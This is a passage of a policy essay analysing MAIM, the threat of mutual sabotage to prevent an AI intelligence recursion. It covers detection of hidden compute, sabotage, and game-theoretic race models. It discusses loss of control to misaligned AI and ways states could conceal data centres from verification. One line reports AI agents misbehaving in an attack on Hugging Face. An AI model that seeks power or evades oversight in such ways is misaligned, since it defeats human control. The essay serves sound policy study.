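The length of the delay depends on how fast the permitted research goes. Suppose superintelligence requires ten more years of progress at the present pace, and a recursion would complete them in one. If states prevented the recursion and research continued at the present pace, the delay would be nine years. If human researchers used AI to work three times as fast, superintelligence would arrive after about three years and four months, and the delay would be only about two years and four months. As AI does more of the permitted research, that research becomes more like the recursion that states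 are trying to prevent.

Even a long delay would address only part of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways of losing control, and they rely on MAIM to prevent only one of them, the intelligence recursion. The threat of sabotage also doesn't oblige anyone to use the extra years well.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threats could lead developers to choose less risky methods. That would help even if the delay were short, but only if rivals could recognise a safer project and were willing not to sabotage it. Otherwise, a careful developer would face the same threat as a reckless one and would have less reason to be careful.

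## Whether the threats would be clear, informed and believed

Most of the published criticism of MAIM comes from people who also fear a race to superintelligence. In April 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) checked the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain clearly where it lies. The rivals must have both the means and the will to respond. The harm they threaten must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must weigh the two when deciding what to do. Abecassis concluded that MAIM would probably fail, mainly because its red lines were unclear and nobody could monitor them.

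### What satellites and power use reveal

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws 700 watts, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares to the consumption of an average American home. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. That much power requires large transmission lines, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the building has to remove. Satellites can detect both the heat and the cooling equipment.

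Satellite detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A million chips would fill about a hundred sites at the 10-megawatt limit. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more than Epoch AI did, because it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites.

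A government that wanted to hide a project could split it up. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a state that divides its chips into islands of 16 to 2,048 and hides each one at an industrial site that uses at least five times as much power. Small islands are harder to notice, but the state needs more of them, and inspectors have to find only one to expose the network. If one candidate site in a hundred contained an island, inspectors who chose sites at random would need about 300 visits for a 95% chance of finding one. That is feasible under a treaty that lets inspectors in, but much harder for spies, who would have to get into each site secretly.

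*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state might completely conceal a working data centre on the seabed, but that rivals would probably notice its construction or maintenance. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult under water. A hidden site could generate its own electricity with a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce more than 100 megawatts.

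It would be easier to track chips from the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company (ASML) makes all the most advanced lithography machines, another (TSMC) makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. States could track every new chip to a known building, but only if they agreed to do so, and this would not find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also notes that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites.

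### Recognising a recursion from outside

A government can find a data centre without knowing what is happening inside. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress, because new algorithms and model designs and better use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, which had cost far less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

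Governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress toward superintelligence. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. American officials could also overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had a superintelligence.

Even inspectors could have trouble recognising an intelligence recursion, because it differs from ordinary AI research mainly in who makes the decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten list methods including tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a company's declared work to check that the results match. These could confirm that a company had trained the model it declared, but probably couldn't show whether a person or an AI system had designed it.

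Hendrycks, whom Abecassis quotes, expects a recursion to last for months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". The best reason to think rivals could detect one is that a company would have to plan before handing its research to AI, and hackers or a disloyal employee could pass on the plans. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks American companies' security is probably too weak to keep China from following their technical work. Arnold expects American spies to have a harder time, because the leading Chinese companies work closely with their government and China puts fewer limits on domestic surveillance. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which reveals some of their progress.

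A state could therefore plausibly learn that a rival intended to start a recursion, but it would find it harder to become certain enough to attack. Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to connect the first signs of its agents' misbehaviour with the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether a red line would leave time to respond

Abecassis objects that a recursion could be over before rivals identified it and reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that he has in mind a recursion lasting days or weeks, whereas most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Limited computing power and the time needed to train each generation of AI favour the longer estimate. But even several months could leave rivals too little time. If research ran at ten times its former speed, eight weeks of confusion would allow about a year and a half of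 progress at the old pace.

Delaney points out that a slow enough recursion would also weaken the argument, because no state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others, and they would have less reason to threaten anyone. Threats of sabotage would work best if a recursion took between a few months and a few years.

Gradual automation is a more serious difficulty. A company might let AI choose 60% of its experiments one month and 65% the next, without any single step that would justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contrast this with nuclear deterrence. They observe that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch.

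Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that no clear rule determines when a NATO country would shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but Russia would probably send more if it were sure none would be shot at.

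These examples show that vague threats can deter, but in both, the victim knows that something has happened. A government notices a national blackout immediately, and radar can usually track a jet. With a recursion, a government would be unsure both where the line was and what its rival had done. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line such as "AGI" can be too vague, which is one reason they want continuing talks.

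Abecassis would move the line to an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals could monitor much more easily. But an earlier line forbids more ordinary business, so a threat of force is less believable. A president might risk a conflict to stop an AI system from building its successor next month, but would struggle to justify bombing a half-finished data centre. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of AI.

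A line based on what models can do would be less sweeping, but developers can't reliably predict their own models' abilities. A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and engineers can improve it further after training by giving it new tools. Foreign spies would have to judge its abilities with less access than the developers have.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't enforce a red line that it can't monitor, and it needs inspections to monitor the line. It could instead threaten something visible, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Spying is a partial solution, because a government might learn enough from it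 to begin demanding inspections, but the government would then be making the most dangerous threats when it knew least.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Successful sabotage might cause only a short delay. Engineers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last undamaged copy. Attacks on hardware are difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI chips may vary in design and belong to several companies, and their operators could switch off the power before an attack spread.

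Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, isn't confident that sabotage would cause a delay of even a few months. He argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that human saboteurs will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking. He also asks what a few months would be worth.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have a similar doubt about physical attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This matters less if only a few sites have enough chips for a recursion. Delaney notes that computing power is still highly centralised, and suggests that China could also do damage without destroying anything, by planting malicious code in an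 American model or simply claiming to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces, which it would need to do to gain a decisive advantage.

Short delays could also add up. If each attack delayed a project by three months and rivals attacked every six months, the project would move at about half speed. But Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that attackers may run out of methods. Each attack reveals a weakness that defenders can repair, so a project that survived the first few would be harder to sabotage again.

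Better security could make the standoff more dangerous as well as less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading projects to use AI to find and fix flaws in their software and improve their physical security and surveillance. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there. This could happen even if most states could still hack the project, because a state with weaker hackers would run out of milder options first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

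Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make big data centres unnecessary. This doesn't refute Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope only for a temporary delay, but nobody knows how long their proposal would remain workable.

### Whether a nuclear power would carry out the threat

The United States and China can each respond to sabotage with force, and the threat of retaliation might deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of future American domination to a risk of nuclear war now.

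Hendrycks and Khoja credit much the same threat with protecting the American power grid. The cases differ, because China has little to gain from blacking out American cities in peacetime but might think its survival depended on stopping a superintelligence. An attack on a remote data centre would also kill fewer people. Still, anyone who thinks nuclear threats keep the grid safe should expect them to discourage at least the more destructive forms of sabotage.

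A government would also have to take this risk on uncertain evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues find it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mowshowitz says that states seldom strike first even when it would make strategic sense, and that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear programme. He worries most about a threat that is "real but not believed", because it would fail to deter the rival and the attack would still follow.

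The threat is believable only if leaders on both sides already take superintelligence seriously. An American president who thought it was a fantasy would hardly expect China to attack over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the main governments "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". They compare the danger that some leaders won't believe in it to a danger in nuclear strategy, where there is always somebody who hasn't heard the message.

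Hendrycks and Khoja expect beliefs to change, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Escalating step by step could also make a threat more credible. Delaney finds this plausible, although China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. Delaney also expects most Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A president could give in and present the decision as a response to safety concerns, but might instead listen to advisers who think any concession looks weak.

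Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, using the case in which the United States leads and China threatens:

- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence
- if so, a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months
- if both happen, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war

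Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that threats and attacks will slow AI by at least six months. That looks too low on Delaney's own definitions, because the first two steps already include a six-month delay and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that this delay happens and the United States also backs down. These are one researcher's guesses, and on either reading China more likely than not won't impose even a six-month delay.

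### Why a government might race anyway

Rehman and his colleagues argue that a government that fully believes the threat might still race, because stopping has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The government loses its project whether it stops or is attacked, but racing gives it some chance of finishing before its rivals act.

Deterrence is also harder when a state has more to gain from cheating. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* sets out a simple rule for when a rational state would break an agreement. The state cheats if the chance of escaping detection times the gain is larger than the chance of detection times the penalty. If the gain were nine times the penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 90% to deter the state. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent security might think the gain was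 far more than nine times the penalty of losing one project.

Abecassis infers that delaying a rival's project wouldn't be enough, and that states would have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Threatening punishment would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also be more likely to lead to war. MAIM would lose much of its appeal, since strategists often regard denial as more stable than punishment.

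Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would still hamper a state determined to race. A more direct answer is that stopping a recursion is much less damaging than losing a project to sabotage. A company that holds back keeps its chips and engineers and can go on selling AI services. If its rivals hold back too, its government also avoids the danger of a foreign superintelligence. Abecassis himself thinks cautious leaders might not risk a huge investment on a project that would probably fail, even if the potential gains seemed to justify the risk.

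The objection is therefore weaker when both sides can see each other holding back, and strongest when a government suspects that its rival is cheating or thinks it can build superintelligence first. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. If so, a government that is close to superintelligence has a strong reason to hurry.

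### How threats could speed up the race

A project that expects sabotage could hide by spreading its work over many sites, restricting what employees know and publishing misleading accounts of its progress. Arnold thinks China might use disinformation to make the United States believe China was further behind than it was, and that doing so would be rational. Rivals would then need more spies, and a spy who can check a project's progress can often also steal its methods. Spying meant to keep the standoff stable could therefore help the slower side catch up and push the leader to move faster.

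The United States could also reject the standoff. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its data centres and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination on red lines. If China did the same, each side would have less information about the other and fewer mild ways to interfere.

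Fear could also lead governments to attack early. In the spiral that Arnold describes, each government expects its rival to attack if the rival believes superintelligence is near, so it decides to attack first, knowing that the other is thinking the same way. The RAND commentary, as Mazarr quotes it, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Not all of these reactions would make AI arrive sooner, since dispersed computers are usually less efficient and defences cost money. But a secret project can be more dangerous even if it is slower, because its staff may be afraid to raise problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states in a standoff might train AI systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which could encourage those systems to seek power. Governments might train such systems anyway, so it is unclear how much risk the standoff would add.

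Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM, because it would frighten the states that were losing. Russia, for instance, might choose war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

This reply is convincing if governments would be that frightened anyway. Mazarr doubts they would be. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one state complete dominance. He says neither American nor Chinese officials have been acting as though such a moment were close. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect their own by defending, dispersing and concealing them. The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, relies on resilience too and doesn't try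 to restrict the pace of progress.

If Mazarr is right, openly threatening sabotage could create fears that governments don't yet have. But if he is wrong and recursive self-improvement produces a sudden leap in AI capability, promises of restraint might not hold after the first alarming intelligence report. Dispersed and concealed projects would also be harder to stop if their owners lost control of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were unsure whether deterrence or a race carried the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI, even though it would give researchers more time.

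### What a stable standoff would require

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, describe "Threat of Sabotage" as one of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Using judgement rather than measurements, they rate the risk of losing control as medium in this scenario, high if the US races to build superintelligence or if governments leave companies largely alone, and low under an internationally agreed halt, which they favour. They also rate the risk of war in the sabotage scenario as high.

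According to Barnett and Scher, stability depends on whether states can detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time it would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level. If rivals needed two months to discover a recursion and another month to disable it, a breakout time of ten weeks would be too short.

Governments could improve the odds by monitoring one another more closely. The Treaty on Open Skies, for example, let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But once AI can automate AI research, breakout may be quick even with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete their most capable systems and convince each other that no copies remained.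 This would be harder to verify than the scrapping of ships, because a model is a set of files and much easier to hide.

Barnett and Scher also list the kind of security that Hendrycks and colleagues want, strong enough to stop theft by criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. This is possible while the best state hackers are much more capable than everyone else. Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM should discourage companies from seeking the highest level of security for this reason. But AI could upset the balance, either by helping ordinary criminals break in or by fixing so many flaws that even a superpower couldn't get in.

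States might avoid this problem by agreeing to give each other access. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. A device that only a rival government could trigger would let companies protect their models from everyone else. Governments are unlikely to accept such a device easily, and companies would have to be sure that criminals couldn't trigger it.

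Governments would also need to develop their methods of sabotage before a crisis, and governments are often slow. Their leaders would have to be willing to use these methods in peacetime, although most known sabotage of this kind has taken place during wars.

Even a standoff that met all these conditions could end in loss of control. Barnett and Scher imagine the United States and China assuring each other that neither will seek dominance. Both might then rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and build a misaligned system. Threats of sabotage would prevent this only if each government feared that the other might lose control of its system, not just that it might seek dominance.

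## What mathematical models of the race show

Game theory gives a more exact way to ask when a government would hold back. A model lists the players, their choices, and a payoff, which is a number for how good each combination of choices is for each player. Suppose two neighboring shops are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both close, both owners rest and lose no customers. If only one opens, it takes the other's customers. If both open, they share the same trade as before and neither owner rests. Each owner does better by opening, whatever the other does, so both open, even though they would both prefer that both shops close.

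A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Both shops opening is an equilibrium, but both closing isn't. This situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, shows that a stable outcome can be bad for everyone. The main question about a race to superintelligence is whether holding back together can also be stable. Most published models leave out sabotage, so they describe the race that threats of sabotage would have to change.

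### A race that somebody must win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built one of the first mathematical models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

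The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much teams differ in capability. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, so teams gain little by skimping on safety.

When none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team also raises the chance that its own AI causes a disaster by ε, which matters in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams,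 it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

In this model, letting the two teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, or from zero to 42% at the lower level of enmity, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This raises a concern about MAIM, which requires governments to watch each other closely. But the teams in the model can respond to what they learn only by going faster, not by negotiating or by stopping or sabotaging a rival.

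In this model, the more a team minds losing the race (its "enmity"), the less difference it sees between losing and causing a catastrophe. At an enmity of 1, the team is indifferent between the two, which few people would accept if the catastrophe were human extinction.

### When restraint becomes stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse or war and can be set as high as one likes.

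The result depends on whether c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is the chance that a country still comes first if only its rival accelerates. The formula gives the expected gain from accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
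| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |

When c is 1, the countries are in the same position as the shops. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of 6. When c is 2, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. Both accelerating is still an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets only 2.4. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each country wants to do what the other does, and both prefer the outcome where both hold back.

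Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away, because the returns from ordinary AI before it arrives matter more. In the example with c at 1, if each country fixes its pace at the start and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if normal development earns about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, normal development must earn 0.6 more. An agreement that holds while AGI is distant could therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

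The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar model to show that a small risk of losing control can make a pause by both sides stable. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable once the risk exceeds 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a country that pauses along with its rival doesn't lose to it.

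A government still needs more trust in its rival to pause when losing the race would be worse, so better verification would help most when governments most fear domination. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20%. In the post's model, a government should pause if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing the race is five times as bad as winning is good, it has to be at least 71% sure.

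Verification also affects how much a country can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an AI agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a renewed race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side notices quickly, the first country to cheat has about a 50% chance of winning if the race avoids catastrophe. Its expected value from cheating is then 0.9, which is less than 1, so it should keep the agreement. If cheating secretly for longer raises its chance of winning to 70%, the expected value rises to 1.26 and it should cheat.

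### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues, who argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, use four variables:

- **The capability gap** is how far one state is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, so a cost of 3 is three times as bad as winning is good.
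- **Technological uncertainty** is how far chance, and not the size of the lead, decides who gets there first.

In this model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state is slower but can still win, and it has no chance of losing control. "Pausing" therefore means slow development with perfect safety, which nobody knows how to achieve.

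In an example with two evenly matched states, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, each state has a 50% chance of winning if both pause, for a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82% and its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is less than 0.5 only if C is above about 1.6, so a state that expects its rival to pause will do the same only above that threshold. If it expects its rival to race, the threshold for pausing rises to about 8.9.

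These two thresholds separate three of the situations that Roussel and colleagues describe. Below 1.6, both states race, which they call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a coordination game, and they call this Trust. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does, which is Safe Harmony. The thresholds move a good deal when the other variables change:

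| Evenly matched states | Only racing is stable if C is below | Only pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The fourth situation, Subversion, occurs when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader does best to pause, even if the laggard races. The laggard does best to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The world then faces about a 6% risk of losing control, all of it from the laggard. Threats of sabotage might be most useful here, because only the laggard needs deterring. This is an inference from the model's payoffs, since the model doesn't include sabotage.

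Roussel and colleagues think decision-makers' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These do show growing concern. But a government would pause alone only if it considered C very high, and a poll can't show that a president considers losing control nine times as bad as winning is good.

### Why a larger disaster might not deter anyone

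Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is aligned, gains its whole value, V. The chance that it is aligned is π. If it is misaligned, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

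- for the player that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player that waits: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, let I be 10, π be 80% and V be 30. If D is 100, a player expects to lose 6 by deploying and 20 by letting its rival deploy. If D is 1,000, the expected losses are 186 and 200. Deploying is better by 14 in both cases, even though the player expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100 and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

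Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that decides not to strike first usually avoids the war, so it has more reason to hold back if the war would be worse. A player that waits in Tan's model has no such reason, because its rival will expose it to the same catastrophe anyway.

Fear of a catastrophe can speed up deployment. A government may believe its own system has an 85% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 80%. If D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000, that difference adds 50 to the value of going first. A limited AI disaster that made everyone more afraid would therefore not slow the race by itself, and might accelerate it if each side trusted its own safeguards more than its rival's.

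Tan would change the payoffs instead. Agreeing to share the benefits of AGI would make losing less frightening. In the example with D at 100, a 40% share for the loser would be enough to postpone deployment until the two players together could expect to gain from it. A large deposit, forfeited by anyone who deployed an uncertified system, would also help. But to have its full effect, the deposit would have to be twice D, the cost of global ruin, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much.

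### Whether waiting is worth anything

Tan's result depends on the assumption that a player gains nothing by waiting, because the rival immediately deploys a system exactly as dangerous as the player's own would have been. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues study countries that have not yet decided whether to start one.

If both players can wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose a year of research would raise the chance of alignment from 80% to 90%. If a player waits, its expected loss is 10 if D is 100, or 100 if D is 1,000, even if it is certain to lose the race a year later. If it deploys now, its expected loss is 6 or 186. It should therefore deploy now if D is 100 but wait if D is 1,000.

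The two positions are closer than they appear, because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, while Abraham and colleagues make no such assumption. In the suicide region, a player would rather deploy than watch its rival deploy, but would most prefer that neither did, which makes this a coordination game. If the status quo has a payoff of zero, a larger D widens the range in which joint restraint would be stable, as Abraham and colleagues found.

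In a newer model, waiting is valuable from the start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. If safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, it takes a year's pause to close the gap opened by a year of racing.

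Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can either race or keep pace with safety. Among the kind of outcomes they mainly study, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only keeping pace with safety is stable when the risk is high, and both are stable in between. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but never rules out a race completely. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

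Contrary to Armstrong and colleagues, they also find that restraint is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's progress. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a longer lead before its rival responds. If the rival can see it speed up, the rival can speed up too, and the prospect of that response deters cheating without the need for sabotage.

| Model | Does one side's restraint lower the total risk? | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
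|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No, both must hold back | Joint restraint becomes stable |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, because a safer state might win | Joint restraint becomes stable, then the only stable outcome |
| Tan | No, the rival deploys at once | None on the decision to deploy |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if the leader pauses | They end profits in any disaster and vary only its likelihood |

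### What happens when the players can sabotage each other

Philip Root of RAND models sabotage directly in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

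The two countries might delay superintelligence by constantly sabotaging each other, but Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a standoff in which the threat of sabotage mostly makes sabotage unnecessary.

Some critics say that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. Under nuclear deterrence, retaliation is almost certain and would destroy the attacker, so each side does best by not attacking. Under MAIM, sabotage might fail, and even when it works the victim mostly loses time, while the first state to build a superintelligence might gain an almost unlimited prize. These critics conclude that a state always does better by trying to build one than by holding back.

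If the payoffs are finite, restraint can be an equilibrium. Whether it is depends on the size of the prize, the chance that sabotage succeeds and what the victim has left. If the prize were infinite, restraint could not be an equilibrium, because even a one-in-a-million chance of winning would be worth more than any ordinary peace. But the same reasoning would make a government accept a nearly certain nuclear war for that chance, so an infinite prize is an implausible assumption.

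Suppose we add sabotage to Tan's model, so that each player can stop the other's deployment with probability q without reducing its own payoff. A player that deploys then expects a payoff of (1 − q)(πV − (1 − π)D) − I, and one that lets its rival try expects −(1 − q)(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is again the same in both cases, because sabotage lowers its probability equally whoever deploys. Deploying is therefore worthwhile only if V is more than I/((1 − q)π). With I at 10, π at 80% and V at 30, a q above 58% is enough to deter both players. If V is 1,000, q has to be almost 99%.

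At first, therefore, sabotage would work only by making the prize unattainable, and the size of the catastrophe would make no difference. Once q was high enough for each player to expect the other to hold back, Tan's premise that waiting means certain defeat would no longer be true. A worse catastrophe would then give the players more reason to hold back, as it does in nuclear deterrence. However, the calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, which might make a player unwilling to carry it out.

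### How strong a threat would have to be

A simple example with invented numbers shows what a threat needs to achieve. Suppose restraint on both sides is worth R = 0.5 to a state. If the state races alone and nobody interferes, it has an 85% chance of keeping control of its system and, if it does, a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 1. It has a 15% chance of losing control, the same risk Roussel and colleagues use, which gives it a payoff of −C. Racing is therefore worth A = 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C.

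Let m be what the state has left if its rival sabotages the project, and q the chance that the rival does so successfully. The threat deters the state if what it stands to lose outweighs what it stands to gain:

q(R − m) > (1 − q)(A − R)

A government that fears losing control is much easier to deter than one that thinks only about winning. If C is 0, A is 0.765, and if sabotage leaves the state with nothing (m is 0), q must be more than about 35% to deter it. If C is 1, A falls to 0.615, and with the same m, q has to exceed only 19%. If C is above about 1.8, racing is worth less than restraint, so no threat is needed to hold the state back.

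The value of m matters at least as much:

| What the sabotaged state has left (m) | Threat needed if C = 0 | Threat needed if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, because the rival also punishes it | 21% | 10% |
| 0 | 35% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 32% |
| 0.5, the same as restraint | No threat short of certainty is enough | No threat short of certainty is enough |

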